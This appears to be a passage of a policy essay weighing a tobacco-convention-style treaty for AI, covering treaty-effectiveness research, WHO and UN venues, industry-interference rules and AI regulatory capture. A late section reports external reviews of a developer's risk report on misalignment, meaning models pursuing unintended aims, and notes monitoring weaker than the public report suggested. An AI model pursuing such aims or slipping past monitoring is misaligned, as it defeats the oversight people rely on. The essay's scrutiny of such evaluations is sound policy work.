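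Villalobos and Maas fear that a vague convention would let governments put off urgent action. They recommend a hybrid that combines a wide scope with firm duties wherever states already agree. The text would list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and an international body would immediately start verifying compliance. Members could also make access to their markets, or to some of AI's benefits, conditional on following the rules. The nuclear non-proliferation system makes a similar offer to its members.

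How well a hybrid works depends on how much states already agree, and that may be very little. Villalobos and Maas point to UN General Assembly resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can endorse that phrase without accepting any limits. Their examples of systems a treaty might prohibit include highly advanced ones capable of longer-range planning. AI companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on their own, so a ban worded that way would cover products that many governments want their own firms to lead in.

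Writing from within public health, Faerron Guzmán (2024) called in *Global health in the age of AI* for a global AI treaty similar to the pandemic accord that WHO's members were then negotiating. It would ban the most harmful uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, regulate others, such as mass surveillance, and hold both states and companies to account. He warned that AI might escape human control without fast and effective rules. He cited the tobacco convention as proof that health professionals know how to win treaties, but health ministries were already responsible for tobacco. Weapons and surveillance belong to defence and interior ministries, and he does not explain why those ministries would accept terms that health officials had helped to write.

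### The Council of Europe's treaty

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it on 17 May 2024 after a committee spent two years on the text. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and Japan, helped to draft it. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with health at most a side issue.

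The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to *UK and US among first signatories of global AI treaty*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states. By comparison, 40 states had joined the tobacco convention within 18 months of its adoption.

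Villalobos and Maas think the treaty would leave large gaps even if it came into force. It contains little about risks from the most advanced models, and its duties mostly repeat existing international law. It also exempts national defence, national security and systems not yet deployed. Each party can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". Outsiders can join only if the existing parties agree unanimously. Villalobos and Maas expect many states to stay away anyway because they had little part in writing the text.

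### Does the tobacco argument carry over?

The case for an AI treaty modelled on the tobacco treaty depends on four premises: AI's harms cross borders, national law cannot contain them, treaties change what states do, and AI is similar enough to tobacco for the precedent to apply.

Either a harmful product or the damage it does can cross borders. Cigarettes cross borders through exports, smuggling and advertising, but the smoker falls ill at home. Similarly, a chatbot that deepens a teenager's depression does its harm where the teenager lives. But a pathogen engineered with AI's help, or an AI system beyond human control, could hurt people in countries that never allowed the product in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues base their case on this kind of damage, and they accept that local or national authorities can manage many other AI problems. The premise is therefore strongest for the catastrophic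 risks that writers on AI and public health mostly set aside.

National law can also do a good deal to regulate consumer products. The EU applies its AI Act to companies that sell AI systems in its market, wherever they are based. In 2023, after Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT, OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for about a month and made changes before restoring it. Rules in a large market can also spread, because a company may find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere. Villalobos and Maas mention the "Brussels", "California" and "Beijing" effects, named after places whose rules have spread this way.

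Small countries have less leverage over AI companies, which can leave their markets. They would gain most from an international benchmark like those that strengthened health ministries against tobacco companies. National rules are also hard to enforce on open-weight models, because developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download and no authority can recall the copies.

A country that builds no advanced AI can do little through its own law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a few governments could do a great deal by regulating them. Near-universal membership suits a tobacco treaty because people smoke everywhere, but for the most advanced AI systems, an effective agreement between the United States and China would achieve more than a treaty with 180 parties that included neither.

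### Whether treaties change what states do

Researchers still disagree about the tobacco convention's effect, so it cannot settle on its own whether treaties work. The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which two of its authors, Poirier and Hoffman, summarise for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team collected 224 studies measuring treaties' effects and pooled the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended results, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

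Some treaties may have done harm. Studies have linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they break them.

The review also found that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules were not. The tobacco convention has no penalties, so it lacks the one feature that seemed to help. On this evidence, the most valuable part of Villalobos and Maas's design is its threat to close markets to states that break the rules. That threat could work against a company that sells chatbots abroad, but it would have much less force against a government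 that builds AI systems only for its own army.

The result may not apply to all treaties. States negotiate trade agreements because they expect to gain from them, and each can answer cheating by closing its own market, so the subject may explain the success better than the legal form does. Security treaties may prevent wars, but wars are so rare that statistics can hardly detect the effect. Health was not one of the six policy areas studied. Poirier and Hoffman also led the 2019 tobacco study that found no faster fall in smoking, so the two unfavourable findings are not fully independent.

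Treaties can also work through means other than legal force. McHardy argues that negotiation and ratification make the resulting rules more credible and legitimate, and Hoffman and colleagues say the tobacco convention can change behaviour through agenda setting, publicity and social pressure. The review offers some support for this view, because treaties showed larger effects at signature than at ratification or entry into force. The Council of Europe's 21 signatures might therefore already have some effect. However, governments may tend to sign when they have already decided to act.

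### AI as a source of national power

A treaty could account for AI's benefits, and for the more limited evidence of harm, by regulating certain designs and moving cautiously. Many governments also regard AI as a source of national power, which is much harder for a treaty to accommodate.

China joined the tobacco convention even though its state tobacco company is the largest in the world. A country that reduced smoking lost some tax income gradually but gained healthier workers, and its rivals won no advantage. But a government that limits its most capable AI systems may fear that a rival will use the pause to pull ahead in weapons, intelligence gathering and economic growth. Both governments might prefer that both hold back, but neither can be sure that the other would. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that states have strong incentives to break their commitments to gain an advantage,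 so they think an agreement would probably need verification and enforcement.

Researchers on environmental treaties call a problem benign when states want the same thing and malign to the extent that their interests diverge, according to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*. Some of them regard the ozone layer as a benign problem for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. Salt pollution in rivers is more malign, because an upstream state would pay for a clean-up that benefits the states downstream. Smoking was nearer the benign end, despite the industry's resistance, but limiting the most powerful AI systems is near the malign end.

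Villalobos and Maas describe how rivalry could lead to two competing treaties. The United States and its allies might write a treaty on model safety that was mild enough to protect their lead. China might then gather countries that felt excluded around a different treaty, with strong duties to share AI's benefits and strict measures against its risks. In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed one AI resolution led by the United States and another led by China, with different emphases. Villalobos and Maas hope that one broad convention could bridge the gap by offering each side some of what it wants. But a text that both sides could sign would probably be vague on the most important limits.

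Rival states can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms control treaties during the Cold War. Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to be more specific and more robust than framework conventions. The Cold War precedent favours a narrow agreement that each side can check over the tobacco method of starting with general duties and trusting members to report on themselves.

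The objection from national power is much weaker for ordinary consumer products. A rule against chatbots that encourage emotional dependence in children would not weaken any army. Governments made this distinction in the Council of Europe's convention, where they accepted duties about AI in civilian life but exempted defence and national security. Companies can reply that every rule slows down the national champion, and ministers may listen, because the same company and sometimes the same model serve both consumers and the state. Even so, a tobacco-style convention looks most achievable for harms that many countries could largely handle alone, while rivals find restraint hardest on the dangers that require international agreement.

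Fossil fuels are a useful comparison because they too are a source of national power and cause harm across borders. In May 2026 Jeni Miller, who directs the Global Climate and Health Alliance, urged health ministers to treat coal, oil and gas as they had treated cigarettes. Her article in Health Policy Watch, *WHO Member States Should Treat Fossil Fuels like Tobacco*, attributes millions of premature deaths a year to fossil fuels. It puts public subsidies for them at $725 billion in 2024 and the annual cost of air pollution, much of it from fossil fuels, at about $8.1 trillion.

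Miller was writing just after a conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, where 57 countries had promised to draw up plans for ending fossil fuel use. She complains that the final text did not mention health. The medical evidence against fossil fuels is much stronger than the evidence against chatbots, and WHO's members had adopted an action plan on climate and health only a year earlier, but this was not enough to get health into an agreement that health officials were not writing. One conference is weak evidence, but it suggests that a health framing has most influence where health officials control the text.

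Miller's requests are also more modest than her comparison with tobacco implies. She asks WHO to document the harm, promote health assessments of new projects, support subsidy reform and guard health policy against industry influence. WHO could do similar things for AI without a treaty. It could also adopt a formal recommendation on chatbots and mental health, as it did on infant formula. A government that disliked the recommendation would lose nothing by letting others go ahead with it.

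### Choosing a host

WHO has clear legal authority to host a treaty on AI and health. Under Article 19 of its constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt a convention on any matter within WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote. Harm to mental health plainly qualifies. Loss of control over AI would qualify only through its effects on health, and delegates could spend years arguing over whether it belonged in the treaty.

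WHO's latest treaty shows how hard it has become to negotiate one. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot yet sign it because they have not agreed on an annex that was originally due in May 2026. Under the annex, states would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

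After the deadline passed, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), written jointly from Geneva and Brasília in June, asked heads of government to help finish the annex, which health ministries had evidently been unable to finish. In September negotiators were still debating which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found their positions converging but reported no consensus, and some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November a French diplomat, Anne-Claire Amprou, returned to help lead the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the Assembly of May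 2027, more than five years after the Assembly launched the negotiations.

Faerron Guzmán suggests that an AI treaty should resemble the pandemic accord, but such a treaty could be delayed for the same reason. The dispute over the annex is about what poorer countries receive in exchange for cooperating, and an AI convention would raise the same question. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want protocols on access to AI and on sharing its profits, and those could take as long to negotiate as the vaccine clauses.

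The United States has also left WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025 and stopped American participation in the pandemic negotiations, and the one-year notice period ended in January 2026. The tobacco convention was open to UN members outside WHO. An AI treaty could copy that clause, which would let the United States join legally, but that is politically unlikely. The United States argued over the text of the tobacco convention and signed it, whereas a WHO treaty on AI would probably begin without the government that has the most power over the leading developers.

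Some people in public health want to enlarge WHO's role anyway. Kickbusch (2026), in *Managing the impact of AI on both human health and planetary health*, suggested that WHO might change its constitution, arguing that AI and the planetary crisis now largely determine people's health. As a practical start, she proposed a WHO taskforce on both subjects. She admitted that the political, financial and sovereignty barriers were serious. Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates the health information network HIFA, replied that WHO cannot be expected to take on such existential challenges and should concentrate on its existing role. His view is more realistic, because WHO has just lost one of its largest funders.

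The United Nations offers a wider forum with weaker powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, and governments discuss policy in the dialogue. Neither can make binding rules, and both cover only non-military AI.

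Diplomats and officials from digital ministries are the natural delegates to such meetings, and they can discuss mental health alongside jobs, inequality and loss of control. Kickbusch wants health to help drive these discussions. A modest way to do this would be for epidemiologists to give the panel evidence, which requires neither a new treaty nor American membership of WHO.

The United States and China, the governments with the most influence over advanced AI, are talking to each other directly but are still a long way from a treaty. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without describing them, according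 to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

The people who attend each of these venues largely determine what gets discussed. Health officials at WHO know about depression and addiction, but they don't control export licences, intelligence agencies or military purchasing, so they could write competent rules on chatbots for children but would struggle to limit the training of a powerful model. The national leaders and security advisers who attend a US–China summit can discuss weapons and loss of control with real authority. They are unlikely to spend the time on teenagers who confide in chatbots, most of whom live in countries not represented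 at the summit. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a few people in a few companies already make decisions about AI for the whole world, and a private bargain between two governments would not fully answer that complaint.

Poirier and Hoffman's evidence slightly favours negotiating among fewer countries. Treaties tended to have less effect as the number of negotiating countries grew, perhaps because consensus among many states weakens the text. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies, of which WHO is one, had no measurable effect, while those from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization did. This comparison somewhat favours the economic bodies, because they handle trade agreements, which do well anyway. It is still some evidence that a vote at WHO would not be enough to change how states behave.

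A single convention for every AI harm would avoid the conflicting rules that Villalobos and Maas fear, but it would also let the hardest issue delay the easier ones, as the unfinished annex has delayed the rest of the Pandemic Agreement. Separate agreements under different bodies risk forum shopping, in which governments steer a subject towards whichever body is likely to treat them most leniently. Companies have the same incentive, and host bodies differ in how they treat companies. Participants in the study *Complex Interventions for a Complex System* wanted a tobacco-style treaty for each unhealthy product, with its own version of the rule against industry interference. The Council of Europe (2026), by contrast, has signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI. An AI company would prefer a host that signs such agreements to the World Health Organization,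 whose best-known treaty tells governments to keep the tobacco industry out of policymaking.

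## Keeping companies out of the policy that regulates them

Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention requires governments, within the limits of their own law, to protect tobacco control policy from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests" when they set it or carry it out. The article is one sentence long and does not specify what this protection involves, so in November 2008 the parties adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*. Researchers who study alcohol, food and gambling companies have since asked for the same rule in their fields, and some critics of AI companies now look to the tobacco experience for remedies.

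### What the guidelines ask governments to do

In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced cigarette makers to release millions of pages of internal documents. A committee of experts studied them for WHO and found that the industry had deliberately tried for years to undermine government and WHO efforts to control smoking, a finding the World Health Assembly cited in 2001. The guidelines WHO published start from the principle that the industry and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". No compromise can satisfy both cigarette companies and health ministries, because the companies profit from the sales that the ministries are trying to reduce.

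Officials should therefore deal with tobacco companies only as far as is strictly necessary to regulate them and their products. They should preferably hold any meetings as public hearings, and otherwise announce each meeting and publish a record of it. They should also avoid giving the impression that the government and the industry are partners.

The recommendations on cooperation are stricter than those on contact. Governments should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, turn down its offers to run youth education programmes, and never accept a company code of conduct in place of an enforceable law. They should also reject any bill or policy that the industry wrote or helped to write. The parties regarded corporate charity as a form of marketing, so ministries should not accept donations from tobacco companies or endorse their charitable projects.

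Under other recommendations, officials who work on tobacco policy should declare conflicts of interest, sell any tobacco shares and tell their institution if they plan to take a job in the industry. Nobody who works for a tobacco company should sit on a committee that sets health policy or represent a country at the Conference of the Parties. Governments should ban political donations from the industry or require full disclosure of them.

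Under the guidelines, governments should also require tobacco companies to report regularly on production, marketing, revenue and lobbying, and penalise false reports, while keeping legal protection for trade secrets. State-owned tobacco companies should get the same treatment as private ones, and the officials who manage them should not also run tobacco control.

Article 5.3 allows some contact between officials and the tobacco industry, though people often mistake it for a complete ban. An official can inspect a cigarette factory, question a manufacturer about smuggled packs or hear its objections at a public hearing. The Norwegian government publishes guidance for officials on such dealings. The guidelines for Article 5.3 cover only public health policy on tobacco, and they are recommendations that each party follows as far as its own law allows.

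### How well governments follow them

The Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control, a campaigning body in Bangkok, has published an index of industry interference five times since 2019. The latest edition, *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), ranks 100 countries, mostly on events between April 2023 and March 2025. Civil society groups in each country score their own government from public information. Scores run up to 100, with higher scores meaning more interference.

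Of the 90 countries that already had a score, 46 did worse than before, 34 did better and 10 stayed the same. Brunei had the best result, at 14, followed by Palau at 30 and Botswana at 33. The worst were the Dominican Republic at 98, Switzerland at 96 and the United States at 94, none of which has ratified the convention. This suggests that the duty makes some difference, although governments close to the industry are also less likely to ratify.

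Most governments keep tobacco companies off the committees that write tobacco policy, so the companies lobby legislators instead. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed a three-year delay to standardised cigarette packs, and the country's anti-corruption commission released documents showing that the members had copied lobbyists' text into the bill's explanatory notes. In 2023, Malaysia's parliament passed a tobacco law without a clause that would have stopped anyone born from 2007 onwards from ever buying tobacco. The deputy health minister admitted that the clause had been removed because of industry lobbying.

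Uganda, which copied Article 5.3 into its own law, still had a dispute of this kind. In April 2025 a parliamentary committee working on a tax bill invited British American Tobacco's Ugandan company and several of its allies to comment on tobacco taxes. Assunta counts this as a breach. But the guidelines allow open contact that is "strictly necessary" for regulation, a phrase governments can interpret broadly, so whether this was a breach depends on whether the committee needed the industry's advice to set a tax.

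Tobacco companies concentrate on ministries other than health, partly because officials there often know little about Article 5.3. Only nine countries have written it into their tobacco control laws, and only 14 have a register of lobbyists. At least 20 governments worked with the industry during the period, for example by signing agreements or running joint anti-smuggling operations. An AI version of the article would face this problem from the start, because digital, trade, finance and defence ministries handle most AI policy.

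The index has weaknesses. The groups that score countries also campaign for stricter tobacco laws, and the centre acknowledges support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation. A secretive government may also look better than an open one because, as the University of Bath's *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* explains, a higher score means that researchers have uncovered more evidence of interference. This makes Brunei's first place hard to interpret, since the country has no elected parliament for companies to lobby in public view.

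The Global Tobacco Interference Index also cannot separate a company's influence from a government's own policy preferences. New Zealand fell from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, the steepest drop in the index's history. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* attributes the drop to the repeal of a law creating a smoke-free generation, tax cuts that benefited Philip Morris, and people moving between political and lobbying jobs. But a new government took office after the 2023 election, and ministers can repeal a health law because they or their voters dislike it.

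A government does not have to be rich to follow the guidelines. Ethiopia scored 35, a point behind Finland and the Netherlands. BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025) concluded from the mix of leading and improving countries that governments need political will.

### AI companies and their regulators

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to document similar conduct by AI companies. It lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, the process by which public bodies come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. The mechanisms fall into five categories. Two are direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations, and conflicts of interest, as when officials take jobs in companies or own shares in them. The others are pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and attempts to shape knowledge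 and public debate, from research funding to exaggerated claims about what AI can do.

Birhane and colleagues then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. Two people read each article separately and then resolved their disagreements. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common, followed by breaches or strained readings of existing law. About half of the articles reported an argument that served to justify the conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

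The figure of 249 is a poor guide to how often capture happens. The 25 shared articles came from a collection the researchers had built on capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of them but in only 3% of the Reuters reports, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. Even the Reuters sample covers only what journalists noticed and thought worth reporting, so it misses private meetings that nobody discovered. Labelling the articles also took a good deal of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen identical labels for 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35. Some of the 27 mechanisms also fit the idea of capture badly, such as copyright infringement, in which a company breaks a law rather than persuading a government to change it.

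The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of this conduct affected a regulation, so their call for policymakers to treat AI companies' power as an emergency goes further than their data. Some of the cases they cite are more persuasive. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI developer Mistral. Companies also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional.

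In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 sets of proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by US federal agencies. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited more research and law.

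Citation counts do not show whose comments officials acted on, and earlier research on other US rules found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence on the final text. Tran and colleagues found little sign of capture in these comments, but anyone can read them, so this channel already meets the openness requirement in the tobacco guidelines. A company that wanted to influence officials unseen would arrange private meetings, which are hard for researchers to count.

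### Ordinary lobbying and hidden evidence

Public health researchers often accuse other industries of following the "tobacco playbook", the methods cigarette companies used against regulation. *The Corporate Playbook* (Snowdon, 2025) argues that most of the playbook is ordinary politics. A widely used list from 2014 has six tactics: supplying information and lobbying, building alliances, proposing alternatives to regulation, going to court, discrediting opponents and offering financial incentives. Researchers have since found some or all of these tactics among companies that sell alcohol, food, baby formula and gambling. But Snowdon points to a review of 35 such papers, none of which compared these industries with a harmless one, so they cannot show that the tactics are distinctive to harmful industries.

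Snowdon's best example is the campaign for England's 2007 ban on smoking in public places. According to staff at ASH, the group behind it, the campaigners lobbied, commissioned research and formed a coalition with medical bodies and trade unions. They also warned pub and restaurant owners that employees might sue them, and tried to split the hospitality trade from the tobacco industry. Snowdon counts five of the six tactics in this campaign.

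He considers Article 5.3 fairly uncontroversial as written, but complains that WHO and campaigners have interpreted it too broadly. Several tobacco control organisations shun anyone with links to the industry, counting even distant relatives and regular social contact as links. He suspects that researchers who apply the playbook label to other industries mostly want to exclude opponents from the debate.

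Snowdon works for the paper's publisher, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. The institute does not routinely name its donors, but British American Tobacco has acknowledged giving it money, which the paper does not mention. That is a reason to check his claims, and anyone can check most of them by looking for a comparison group in the studies he lists or reading ASH's own account. The researchers on the other side have funders too. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, supports Birhane's laboratory, but a charitable foundation does not lose sales when a government passes a stricter law.

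Snowdon is right about the missing comparison, and his criticism applies to Birhane and colleagues, who did not examine how campaign groups try to influence AI policy, although those groups also lobby, sponsor research and run public campaigns. But he gives too little weight to money. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and few campaign groups could match that. Several of the 27 mechanisms are also hard to describe as ordinary politics, including bribery, retaliation against whistleblowers and officials' shareholdings in companies they oversee.

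Snowdon concedes that cigarette makers did worse than lobby. From the 1950s they insisted that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer, and they sometimes suppressed their own research. He considers the scandal to be what executives hid about the dangers and addictiveness of cigarettes. Campaigners would agree, so concealment is a firmer basis for special rules than tactics that both sides use.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating the most advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the history of consumer products, including tobacco, to argue for public information from companies and independent checks on their safety claims, an approach it sums up as "trust but verify". It recommends protecting whistleblowers, giving legal protection to outsiders who test AI models, and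 setting up a system for reporting harms after release. It also recommends that policymakers draw on the industry's expertise.

The Californian advice addresses concealment better than the best-known parts of Article 5.3 do. Officials can't learn what is in a company's files by avoiding the company. They need the power to demand documents and punish false answers. The tobacco guidelines also recommend this, but that recommendation gets much less attention than the limits on meetings.

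### The case for an AI version

Anyone who wants to extend Article 5.3 to AI companies has to show that the companies' interests cannot be reconciled with the public's, that the companies use their access to weaken rules, and that governments can write good rules without them.

AI companies have a conflict of interest, but its severity varies between products. Tobacco policy aims to reduce smoking, a goal no cigarette company can share, whereas governments want people to use AI in medicine, science and education. An AI company can sometimes profit from giving regulators what they want, such as a more reliable product. The conflict is sharpest when revenue depends on the harmful feature, for example if a companion chatbot earns more the longer lonely people talk to it. It is also serious among developers of the most advanced models, because the first company to release a model gets the reward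 while everyone shares the danger.

Even so, few of these conflicts are irreconcilable in the tobacco guidelines' sense. AI companies are more like drug companies than tobacco companies, because governments need drug companies' products and have good reason to check their data. Snowdon cites a warning that banning politicians from dealing with drug companies would have been disastrous during the COVID-19 pandemic.

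The evidence that companies try to weaken AI rules is reasonably good, but nobody has measured how often they succeed. McHardy's case for shutting tobacco companies out of policymaking has the same weakness.

How much governments need companies' help depends on the rule they are writing. They can tax tobacco, create smoke-free places and require picture warnings without knowing how a cigarette factory works, and any laboratory can buy cigarettes and test them. Similarly, a legislature could set a minimum age for companion chatbots or ban sexual deepfakes without asking developers for anything. A limit on how much of its research a company may let AI systems carry out would be harder to write without the company, which holds nearly all of the relevant evidence, including its training methods and internal tests.

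Governments can also choose how to protect policy from company influence. Exclusion keeps companies out of the bodies that write policy, while disclosure lets them take part but makes them reveal their meetings, payments and evidence. Independent funding means that the people who study or test a product do not rely on its maker for money. Article 5.3 relies mainly on exclusion and uses disclosure for the contact that remains, but in some AI cases exclusion would be useless or harmful.

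### A company scientist on a UN panel

The tobacco guidelines would keep a cigarette company's employee off any government committee that sets or carries out health policy. An identical rule for AI companies arguably would not keep their scientists off the UN scientific panel that assesses AI research, because the panel does not set or carry out policy. But its assessments will influence what governments regard as settled, and cigarette makers did much of their damage by casting doubt on settled science.

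Excluding the scientist from the panel handles this case with fairly little loss, because the scientist could still submit evidence and answer the panel's questions in public without helping to decide its conclusions. But companies employ many of the people who best understand the newest models, so a panel without them may be slower to notice a change.

A rule about employers would also miss many people with similar ties to technology companies. Birhane and colleagues describe academics who draw high salaries from these companies while publishing under a university's name, and others whose doctorates or projects the companies fund. Disclosure would cover these people if the panel asked about grants and computing power as well as wages. More public money for AI research would reduce the number of experts with company ties.

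### Evidence that only the company holds

Excluding companies would do the most damage where they hold the evidence. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this argument using the company's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

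After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Evaluators who refused to deal with the company could not have discovered this. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after receiving its comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues did not have the wider access that Anthropic had begun to give METR by mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and report their conclusions to the public.

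The limits of this arrangement became clear in November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves less time to check the safety of each new model. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

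In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, released in August, the company said AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below double and considered a higher figure plausible. This gap is far smaller than what cigarette makers hid, but the public learned of it only because an outsider had read both versions.

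Critics doubt that such private access is enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's confidential judgement. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk and cannot develop them without examining the evidence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions the independence of the evaluator, METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

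Independent funding solves only part of this problem. Anthropic already accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Governments could go further and pay evaluators from a compulsory levy on developers. Britain made a similar change in 2025, replacing gambling companies' voluntary donations for research and treatment with a levy, so the companies no longer choose who gets the money. But a levy would not weaken friendships between evaluators and company staff, and it would not give METR a right of access to a company that wanted it to leave.

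Only a law can give evaluators a right of access that companies cannot withdraw. The tobacco guidelines come close by recommending compulsory reports and penalties for false ones, but an AI version would have to treat trade secrets differently because much of the evidence about advanced AI is commercially valuable. Bank supervisors are a precedent because they read confidential records without publishing them, and banks cannot send them away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also made the comparison with banking when he promised to admit outside evaluators, but his company's commitment was voluntary.

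### Company leaders who ask for regulation

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and in October a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. Cigarette makers seldom asked for stricter laws. One well-known exception is Philip Morris, which supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Its smaller rivals opposed the law and complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader.

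Anthropic's draft was a variation on an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others. He thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Under the tobacco guidelines, legislators would reject such a draft because of who wrote it. That rule is useful for AI because legislators can apply it without deciding whether a chief executive is sincere, and even a sincere company can write a bill that suits its own position. Legislators would lose little, since they could write their own bill and invite the company to criticise it at a public hearing. They could also listen to a company's warnings about AI without adopting its text. Disclosure would help too, because the public learned of this draft from a leak.

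The tobacco guidelines on voluntary agreements fit AI less well. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A government that followed the tobacco rules strictly would refuse to endorse any such pledge, giving up the only outside access it could get until legislators passed a law. Meanwhile, developers release new models every few months. A better rule for AI would let governments accept voluntary commitments but forbid them to treat these as a substitute for legislation. The tobacco guidelines also warn against that substitution.

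### Governments that own or depend on AI companies

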